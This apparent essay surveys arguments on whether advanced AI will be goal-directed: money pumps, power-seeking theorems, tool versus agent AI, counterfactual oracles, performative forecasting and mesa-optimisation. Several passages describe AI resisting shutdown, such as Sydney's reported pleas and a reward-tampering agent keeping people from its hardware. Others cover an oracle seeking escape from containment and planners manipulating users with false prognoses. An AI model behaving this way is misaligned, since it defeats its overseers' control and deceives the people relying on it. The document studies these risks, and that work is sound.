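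Newer work extends money pumps to other kinds of preference. In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that agents are exploitable under very general conditions if they care whether they know the probabilities in a gamble. Such an agent might prefer to bet on an urn known to be half red rather than one with an unknown mixture.

### Would an advanced system have to be unexploitable?

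Even if every violation of the axioms made a money pump possible, an advanced system might tolerate some violations, as large companies already do. Suppose three directors vote on sites for a factory. One ranks them X, Y, Z; another Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences go in a circle, but companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets.

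Companies with circular preferences survive partly because a money pump requires someone who knows about those preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades in the right order. People who want to cheat a company usually have easier methods, such as lying about what they are selling. A system that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to lies, threats and better-informed traders.

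Perfect consistency is also impractical in a complicated world, because checking every possible choice against every other takes far too much computation. A developer could instead put the same effort into teaching the system to detect fraud. A system with circular preferences might even resist correction, because if it prefers C to A, it has a reason not to build a successor that pays to exchange C for A.

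Some violations don't cause a sure loss. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a weaker argument for continuity. An agent violates continuity if it would pay a penny to remove any risk of some disaster, even a risk of one in a trillion. This may be a strange way to spend money, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return for each penny.

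These points weaken the argument but don't refute it. Developers will fix serious mistakes they notice, so training should make systems more consistent in situations that arise often and where errors matter. Yudkowsky's conclusion was about how a machine would look to humans, and he allowed that it might go in circles too subtle for us to see. But pressure to stop wasting resources affects only how well a system pursues goals it already has, so it doesn't give a goal to a system without one.

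### The case against a single utility function

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that developers shouldn't give a utility function to an AI that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. His reason comes from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several principles that most people find compelling. One such proof, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows:

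1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. If we make these people even happier and add others whose lives are barely worth living, the result isn't worse.
3. If we added enough people, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the people we added.
4. It would be better still if everyone were slightly happier.

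The final population still consists of people whose lives are barely worth living, but it is better than the very happy population in step 1, which contradicts that step. Any utility function over populations must therefore violate at least one of the four principles.

Eckersley recommends giving the AI uncertain objectives instead. The AI could leave some comparisons open, as in a preferential gap. He proves that it would have to leave at least two open, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it by transitivity.

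Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 100%. At least one principle must therefore have at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a circle of n + 1 comparisons, this minimum chance is 1/(n + 1).

An AI that was unsure in this way would need another rule for deciding what to do. Eckersley suggests it could ask a person, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, but he admits that none of these is ideal.

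He also conjectures that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the exception in the second may be very large. An uncertain agent could still want money and computers, and people who can switch it off threaten all its objectives.

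The argument shows why someone might choose to build a system with incomplete preferences, and EJT's policy suggests that such a system could avoid money pumps. Current practice doesn't encourage such designs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for collecting training data by asking people which of two answers is better, with no option to say that the two aren't comparable. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which looks for utility functions in language models, includes completeness in its definition of coherent preferences.

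### Why most maximisers would keep their options open

If a system does maximise something, a simple calculation suggests that it will often seek power. In this calculation, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent will stay forever. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. A reward function gives each of the four rooms a number.

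Suppose we draw the four numbers independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to have the highest number, so three quarters of reward functions favour the right door, which leads to three of the four rooms, although none of them assigns any reward to doors or choices. If the left door meant being switched off and the right door led to a million possible futures, all but about one in a million reward functions would favour staying on.

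Theorems about power-seeking extend this kind of counting to more complicated environments and formalise the case for instrumental convergence. They concern optimal policies, which are the best ways to behave given some reward. A system that doesn't maximise a reward over the rooms isn't choosing a door for what lies behind it, so the calculation doesn't apply to it. The counting therefore can't show that a superintelligence would be a world optimiser.

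The result also depends on the assumptions about rewards. If the three rooms on the right always have the same reward, each door is best half the time. The same is true if the reward depends only on which door the agent opens, as it could with Shah's utility functions over histories. The agent's freedom to choose a room later matters too. If the right door led to one of the three rooms at random, and the rewards came from a symmetric distribution, half of all reward functions would favour each door.

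Gaining power can also reduce a system's reward. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of three rooms is then worth 0.75 on average and a single room 0.5. If opening the right door carries no penalty, it is the better choice under 75% of reward functions, but if it subtracts 0.5 from the reward, it is better under only about 27%. For a system that would have to fight people to avoid being switched off, what it would lose by fighting matters as well as the number of futures it would gain.

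Developers also don't choose reward functions at random. They try to reward useful behaviour, and may succeed or fail in systematic ways. The calculation is a warning that a carelessly chosen goal may favour keeping options open, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown.

### Would an optimiser stay one?

A system that starts out as an optimiser might not remain one. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence that people design will sooner or later rewrite its utility function and stop working. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle, with the utility function

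u = 100 − n if the blocks are in order, and −n otherwise

where n is the number of steps so far. If the program can solve the puzzle in two steps, the best score it can get is 98. But if it can also alter its own code, it could replace the function with one that always returns infinity. No arrangement of the blocks can beat that, so the program leaves the puzzle unsolved and does nothing more. Menezes adds that protecting the function would only delay this, since a superintelligence could by definition defeat any protection that humans designed.

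He makes an exception for systems that evolve. Evolution keeps whatever persists, so a system that made itself inert would disappear and others would replace it. A designed superintelligence might also start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite itself. He concludes that better protection against self-rewriting makes a designed system more dangerous, because it leaves more time for such a process to start.

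The argument depends on which function the program uses to judge the change. Menezes scores the rewritten program with its new function, which returns infinity. If the program uses its current function instead, rewriting itself scores −1, because it takes one step and leaves the blocks out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. The program would therefore leave its utility function alone. Daniel Dewey made this point in *Learning What to Value*, and Shah cites it in his discussion of systems that seize control of their own reward. A superintelligence may be able to change its goal, but its current goal usually gives it a reason not to.

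Some systems might still behave roughly as Menezes predicts. An agent that wants the number in its reward register to be as high as possible has a reason to tamper with the register, but it might not become inert after doing so. If each second can add at most one point to its total, the agent will want to keep the register full for as long as it can, which means staying switched on and keeping people away from the hardware. It becomes harmless only if nothing that happens later can change its score.

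A goal can also give a system a reason to change that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI might modify its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. For instance, an AI that wants to make paperclips might get more steel if its suppliers could verify that it now also valued keeping its word. Miller and colleagues think that AIs in very competitive environments might end up with nearly identical utility functions, shaped by how other agents respond to them. Such an AI would no longer have exactly the goal its builders gave it, but it would still be an optimiser.

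## Is a system that only gives answers or plans free of goals?

No theorem about rational choice implies that a system must have a goal, so developers might be able to build a superintelligence that only displays its conclusions and leaves people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). He complained that the institute simply assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post, reproduces this part of his critique.

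Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because nothing in it depends on whether the driver takes the route. Karnofsky describes a tool as following two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data.
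2. Display that action, its likely results and some alternatives.

An agent follows the same first instruction, but its second instruction is to carry out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky believed that they could do this with nearly all modern software.

Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles. The institute's writers usually imagined an oracle as a hostile AI kept in confinement, or as one with a carefully designed goal of being helpful. His tool has no goals, so it doesn't need to be confined.

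### The design in code

Karnofsky had already discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published their exchange, which includes a sketch of the program. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
score = work_out_what_user_wants(request)
best_score = minus infinity
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
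    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = score(outcome)
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Karnofsky thought only `predict` would have to exceed the abilities of existing humans and computers. He expected it to be a human-quality prediction method running on better hardware with more data. `report` would work like the Google Maps display, breaking the action into parts and showing what would probably happen at each stage.

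Tallinn worried about what an oracle might do while working out an answer, such as turning the whole planet into computer hardware to solve a hard problem or check the solution. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness* made a related argument, that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". Good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the system has to choose carefully what to learn and which ideas to pursue.

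That is a good argument that the system must be a search optimiser. But like the program that searches for proofs, it won't try to acquire computers unless acquiring them is one of the options it compares. Karnofsky's program takes its data and hardware as fixed. If more data would help, it can display a suggestion that someone collect it.

Tallinn's other objection was that someone could easily connect the tool to a short "master" program. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, and expected a reckless owner to use it to develop superweapons. His claim was that the tool wouldn't deceive its user, which could be true even if the user were the main danger.

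### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) called four parts of the tool AI design "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without examining every possible plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

Karnofsky's loop goes through every possible action, which is impossible for most interesting problems. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. There are 18 ways to turn a face, so there are 18²⁰, or about 10²⁵, sequences of 20 turns. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 400 million years. We can easily test whether a sequence solves the cube, but we have no quick and perfect way to measure how far a position is from being solved. According to Yudkowsky, it took researchers 15 years to prove that some position needs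 at least 20 turns, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

A practical planner therefore has to take shortcuts, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request. Yudkowsky would start a route planner with A* search, which estimates the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first. A faster version may miss the best route, but the route it finds is guaranteed to be at most a known factor longer. Nobody has a similar guarantee for a plan to cure a disease. Yudkowsky adds that a planner able to beat humanity's best solution to the cube would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

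This shows that Karnofsky's program would not work as written, but using shortcuts does not by itself give a planner goals. The search algorithm A* uses them to choose which routes to examine, and it still only ranks routes. The danger is greater if the planner invents its own methods, because one of them might be an agent. This could happen, for example, in a search for a program that finds other programs quickly.

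Explaining the plan is harder than Karnofsky's sketch suggests. If someone asks Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could require an understandable plan, but the system would then need a rule for choosing among explanations.

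Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky takes this as a warning about scoring explanations by whether their predictions are accurate. Scoring them by whether the outcome is good could reward a false statement that leads the patient to do something the system rates highly. Scoring them by the patient's happiness would favour persuading the patient to take drugs. He concludes that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics.

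### What does the planner rank?

The example of the patient depends on an ambiguity in `predict`, which a commenter on Karnofsky's objection pointed out. The function could predict what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program displayed it, and these outcomes can be very different.

Suppose the program predicts what would happen if the patient carried out each action. Suicide might still come first, because it costs nothing and removes the disease. The patient would see this absurd recommendation and realise that the request needed another condition. Suppose instead that the program predicts what would happen after it displayed each possible message. It might choose the false prognosis because of how the patient would react, and the patient would have no obvious reason to object.

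The first program is a search optimiser over plans, and the second is a world optimiser that acts through messages. Karnofsky's description fits the first, because his program calls `report` after the search and never scores the report. This works if the display has a fixed format, such as a map with a journey time. But if the program chooses its explanation by predicting how well the user will understand it, it is already trying to change what the user believes. Teaching someone accurately is a fairly harmless goal, but Yudkowsky is right that it takes work to specify without also rewarding manipulation.

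Some LessWrong commenters complained that Yudkowsky had responded to a stronger design than the one Karnofsky had proposed. They said he had shown at most that some tools would be dangerous, and that his remarks about original research didn't apply to Google Maps, which works without doing any. One added that automated theorem provers had found results humans had not, without doing research as humans do.

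These commenters were right that Karnofsky's evidence came from ordinary software, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that every powerful tool would secretly be an agent. But Karnofsky was proposing a general system, and had told Tallinn that it might easily be intelligent enough to cure every disease. Google Maps is weak evidence about such a system, because its programmers chose what it would search over and how it would display the result. Another commenter suggested combining many narrow tools with one that selects which to use. That might keep some of Google Maps' advantages, though people would still have to build a tool for each kind of question.

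Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world; and tools, which are not designed to behave as if they had goals. This definition of a tool depends on what the designers intended, so it leaves open whether a tool could pursue a goal anyway. Bostrom worries that a sufficiently powerful search could make a tool dangerous in the same ways as an agent.

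His definition of an oracle also doesn't specify the oracle's motives. An oracle could be Karnofsky's program, or an agent that would do anything to escape but can only send text. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an AI that affects the world only through its answers, and finds considerable difficulties even with this restriction. Karnofsky objected that the paper assumed the oracle was an agent in a box. That assumption is reasonable for testing a box, since a box that can contain only harmless systems is useless, but it doesn't show that a question-answering system would want to get out.

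### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, returned to the subject in a long online discussion. Ngo thought AIs could come to understand the world much better than humans while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He asked Yudkowsky to consider a system that made better plans than any human but only wrote them down.

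Yudkowsky asked how the system would select its plans. He said that if it designs tiny machines by specifying strands of DNA, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends the specification directly to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. He compared a planner that doesn't aim at consequences to "nonwet water", because a plan is by definition a path to some outcome. On this view, the danger comes from the work people want done, regardless of what kind of system does it.

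Ngo replied that a system can produce plans for achieving a goal without trying to achieve it. Suppose a planner is given a description of an imaginary situation and returns a plan that would work there. It isn't trying to bring anything about in our world, because the situation doesn't exist. Yudkowsky accepted that this design was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce it, and he warned that a plan that would kill its users in the imaginary situation might also kill them in reality. If someone described the real world to the planner instead, it would produce plans for the real world with no change to its internal workings.

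Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code could turn a system that describes plans into one that executes them.

His argument that plans can be dangerous is convincing. Suppose engineers ask for the cheapest way to stop a river from flooding a town, and the planner designs a dam that will slowly poison the water supply downstream. Having people review the plan helps only if they can find the fault. If the engineers miss it and build the dam, it will do as much damage as if a machine had built it.

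A planner can recommend a harmful plan without having a goal in the world. If it ranks dam designs by cost and flood protection, it will recommend one that poisons the water only when that design happens to score well. The ranking gives it no reason to hide the poison, so an engineer who asks about water quality should get an honest answer. A planner that ranks its messages by whether they lead to a finished dam would have a reason to mislead the engineer. Both planners could recommend the same dam, but questions and independent checks would be much more useful with the first planner.

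Ngo thought that training might affect how a system divided its effort between solving a problem and manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. For systems somewhat more capable than humans, he asked whether developers could get one to spend 99% of its time on the first and 1% on the second. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing tiny machines would be lethal even if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought.

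This reply is strong if the 1% contains a workable plan for murder, but weaker if it consists of habits such as flattery, which could distort a report without helping the system to kill anyone. Ngo was also talking about systems only moderately beyond human ability, while Yudkowsky believed that preventing a catastrophe would take much more capable ones. Ngo begins his written follow-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that AIs have met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need.

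Yudkowsky similarly conceded that developers could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent. He thought this would be much easier than building an equally safe system for science, because science involves forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments. His claim was mostly about what developers would probably build first with methods like today's, and he said his model of intelligence ruled out very little in principle.

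### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that outputs only probabilities, rather than plans, may be less safe than it seems, because a forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose a regulator publishes a system's forecast of the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is low, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 10%. If it is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 99%. A forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate once depositors had heard it.

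Now suppose the system chooses its forecast to minimise its expected squared error. The error is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't, so an accurate forecast of p has an expected squared error of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the high one. The system would announce 99% and cause the run. It would be a world optimiser because it chose its output for its effect on depositors, even though it told no lies and had no preference about banks as such.

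Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. This is guaranteed only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their forecasts of yes-or-no events to manipulate the world. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model where users can audit the expert.

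The incentive can even favour an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the chance that a concert sells out is 30% plus half of the published forecast, because a high forecast makes fans hurry to buy tickets. The only accurate forecast is 60%, since 30% plus half of 60% is 60%, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the system announces 100%, the true chance rises to 80%. The forecast is then 20 percentage points too high, but its expected squared error is only 0.2, because the concert usually sells out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule can favour an inaccurate forecast for some relationship between forecasts and events, even when exactly one forecast is accurate.

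These examples involve a system that compares forecasts by what would happen after it announced them. A system fitted only to past data need not do this. Training adjusts the system so that its forecasts match recorded results. Those results have already happened, so the forecasts cannot affect them, and training does not favour forecasts that would have made the world more predictable.

Before anyone published forecasts, 30% of concerts sold out, so the system learns to forecast 30%. Once the agency publishes this figure, 45% sell out. If developers retrain the system on the new results, it forecasts 45%, and publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 52.5%. With further rounds of retraining, the forecasts approach 60%, the figure that remains accurate once published. A system that chose its forecast to minimise its error would instead announce 100%.

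Fitting a system to past data does not make its forecasts harmless. If the bank's records came from a month of panic, the system might forecast a 99% risk and start another run. But it would cause the run by accident. Given records from a calm month, it would forecast 10%, even though forecasting 99% would cause a run and so give it a smaller error.

Developers could also create the incentive by training the system through trial and error on forecasts that people read, and rewarding it when its errors are small. In the concert example, forecasts of 100% would then score best, and training would reinforce them. Even a system trained only on old records might develop a goal of reducing its future errors, so researchers have looked for training methods that ignore the effects of predictions.

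### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove the incentive even if the oracle does choose its answers to maximise a reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. They model it as an arbitrarily intelligent system that gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and assume that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their design works as follows:

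1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever sees the answer.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

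R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Only unread answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15% if nobody publishes a forecast. If the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, no depositor can see it and panic, so the chance stays at 15%. An answer of 15% then has an expected squared error of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, while an answer of 99% has one of about 0.83. The oracle therefore answers 15%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which what happens when people read the answer does not affect the oracle's reward.

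Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An accurate published forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

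The design gives up some accuracy for safety, and for some questions this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. It also describes a version in which answers are erased only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning, so the operators don't have to discard real answers.

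Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that people believe are safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to send a persuasive message, but it wouldn't prevent the bank run, because a choice between "low risk" and "high risk" is enough to cause one. They warn against asking this kind of oracle any question whose answer can make an unlikely event likely.

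The counterfactual oracle has practical limits too. The automatic system must measure the result without being open to manipulation. After an erasure, the operators mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict how people would react to the second one's answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody reads the answer, or there is no result to score.

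The design is hard to use for plans because it needs a test to score the oracle's answer. The operators can choose a treatment in advance and test it whatever the oracle predicts. But if they ask the oracle to invent a treatment, they can score the unread answer only by having a machine make and test the treatment. The answer would then affect the world before the oracle received its reward, so the oracle would again have a reason to choose an answer for its effects.

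## Do hard tasks and competition turn tools into agents?

Developers who could build a superintelligence that only displays plans might still choose to build one that carries them out, or might build an agent by accident. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022) gives the usual reasons people expect AI to be goal-directed: goal-directed behaviour is valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and systems that have some goals may become more goal-directed, according to coherence arguments. Coherence arguments don't show that a system without goals would acquire one, so the case for expecting goal-directed AI depends mostly on usefulness and training.

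### Results instead of advice

The writer Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky's tool AI proposal in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that people want outcomes, and that advice is a poor substitute. A driver wants to reach a destination and would rather not drive at all. An investor can't use even excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds, because that time will pass before anyone can read it.

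Waiting for a person also limits speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much faster a process becomes when only one part of it improves. If that part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a trading firm spends two seconds on each decision, one while a program picks a trade and one while a person approves it. A program ten times as fast would cut the total to 1.1 seconds, making the firm about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast program would leave one second of review, so speeding up the program can at most double the firm's speed.

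The speedup from removing the person grows as the program improves. With the original program, removing the person cuts the time from two seconds to one. With a program that needs only a hundredth of a second, it cuts the time from 1.01 seconds to 0.01, which makes the firm 101 times as fast.

This matters most when each decision is urgent. If decisions can wait, the firm can hire 100 reviewers to approve 100 trades a second, although each trade will still take at least a second. A drug company whose clinical trial will last three years loses almost nothing by letting a chemist spend a day checking the AI's choice of compound.

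People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mostly chose between moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

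Gwern's example of YouTube shows that a system can become a world optimiser while still only making suggestions. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning to choose recommendations for their later effects on viewers. The work's lead author said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state", and called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

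Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and Eric Drexler has forecast that narrow AI services will win out economically. The economic argument also supports only a limited kind of goal. A passenger who wants to get to the station needs a car that steers there, but the car doesn't need a goal that lasts beyond the trip. Customers have little reason to pay for a system with a permanent goal that they can't change.

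### From chatbots to agents

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that tools should be our default picture of advanced AI. In April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they could now judge that prediction (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*).

JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side would have expected, but it was also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected such general ability to require agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed that AI was so non-agentic. He argued that language models predict humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade people not to shut it down.

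Daniel Kokotajlo thought that developers were moving towards building agents. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, couldn't take long series of actions without human involvement, and couldn't learn as they went along, provided that nobody had deliberately slowed progress towards agents.

Companies now sell systems that can take long series of actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, which gives a language model tools, a memory and software to coordinate its work. The system observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, checks the result and repeats the process until it achieves its goal or uses up its budget. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article about how the law should deal with such systems, explains that an agent with access to files, browsers and other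 services can take actions that an ordinary chatbot only describes.

One of the results Genewein and colleagues list is the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Anthropic's Claude did the work while the engineer Jarred Sumner supervised. Checking each line for ten seconds would have taken one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, so approving every line would have removed most of the benefit.

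The first two of Kokotajlo's conditions therefore no longer hold, well before his deadline of 2028. Karnofsky was wrong about what would become the default, at least for the most capable commercial products, but this doesn't refute his claim that a tool could be very powerful. Genewein and colleagues think it highly plausible that falling computing costs will turn the cognitive work today's AIs can do into a cheap commodity. Tasks that still needed humans would then become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

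AI systems differ in how much they do without approval. *The Law of Stop* describes a range from tools that propose an action and wait for permission, through systems that return control when something unexpected happens, to systems that run continuously unless a person overrides them. Most of these products get their tasks from users. Their commercial success shows that people want AI to pursue goals, but it doesn't show that the AI would keep pursuing a goal after its user had dropped it.

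### Does choosing what to compute require a goal?

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking. A system can learn more if it decides which parts of its input to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Gwern counts these decisions as actions, and points out that algorithms that learn how to act can also learn to make them.

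Suppose an engineer knows that a seal fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,024°C and wants to find that temperature to within one degree. A test at 512°C shows which half of the range contains the answer, and a test in the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the engineer could only read the results of tests at random temperatures, narrowing the range to one degree would take about 2,000 tests on average.

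Gwern gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except communicating. Its best strategy comes from a larger set, so

best score available to an agent ≥ best score available to a tool

The inequality compares the best possible strategies, but training may not find them. Gwern therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

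An extra ability can make a system less accurate. Suppose a medical system answers 90% of questions correctly from memory. If it also searches the web when it is unsure, it answers 95% correctly. But if it searches every time and uses false information from unreliable websites, it answers only 80% correctly. Searching helps only if the system learns when not to search. Some lessons are also too dangerous to learn by trial and error, such as which chemicals will cause an explosion in the laboratory.

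A system can choose its own computations without being a world optimiser. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it can control its own work, by breaking a goal into parts, asking itself intermediate questions and deciding when to stop, or if it has access to an environment, such as a set of files it can change. An oracle can control its own work without having access to an environment. For example, a theorem prover might abandon one approach after a minute because another looks more promising. It ranks approaches by how likely they are to lead to a proof, so it is still only a search optimiser.

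Experiments are different because they change the world. A system that runs the seal tests chooses each temperature for what the result will reveal. This makes it a world optimiser in a weak sense, since it prefers the outcome in which it knows the answer. That preference is fairly harmless if the system can choose only the temperature. But if it could also send emails and spend money, it might buy more seals or try to stop the engineer from ending the tests early.

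Gwern quotes Bostrom's similar worry that software planning its own search might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. As with Tallinn's oracle, this can happen only if the system's options include actions in the world.

A system can gain a lot without such options. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern uses this to show the value of acting, but all the actions in that self-play took place on simulated boards. Biologists don't have a perfect simulator of the human body, so an AI studying disease would need real experiments. People could still run the experiments for it, or let it choose from a fixed list, though this would be somewhat slower.

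### When training produces an optimiser

An agent might also appear without anyone choosing to build one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a model that is itself an optimiser. They use the strict definition that Demski questioned, under which an optimiser must search internally. They call the training procedure the base optimiser and any optimiser it produces a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below".

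Training can produce good performance by giving a model habits that work, or by giving it the ability to work out what to do in each case. Hubinger and colleagues compare these with a simple calculation. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different strategy, and training can apply P bits of optimisation power in total. It costs f(x) bits to produce a model that can apply x bits of its own to whichever version it faces. Training divides the remaining bits equally between the versions, so the total for each is

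(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 10 bits of training, so f(x) = 10x. If there are 5 versions, a model with only habits gets 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 bits for each version, while a model that uses all its training on search gets only x = 100. If there are 100 versions, habits provide only 10 bits for each, but search still provides 100, because the model can use the same ability on every version.

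Varied tasks therefore favour models that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that the versions have nothing in common. In practice, someone who has learned to drive one car can drive most others, so habits can also help in new situations.

Other features of training also affect whether a system learns to search. A preference for simple models may favour search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty for slow answers favours habits over search. Training by small corrections may fail to find a search algorithm if most of the algorithm's parts are useless until nearly all of them are in place. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the chance of mesa-optimisers by training separate systems on narrow tasks.

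A mesa-optimiser need not be a world optimiser. For example, a model that searches for a path through a maze ranks only paths. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about models whose objectives and search methods also work in the real world. Training seems more likely to produce such models when it rewards real effects, such as sales or a working website, than when it rewards correct proofs.

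The model's objective may also differ from the one its developers rewarded. In an example from the paper, developers train an agent to reach the doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully navigate to some other red object.

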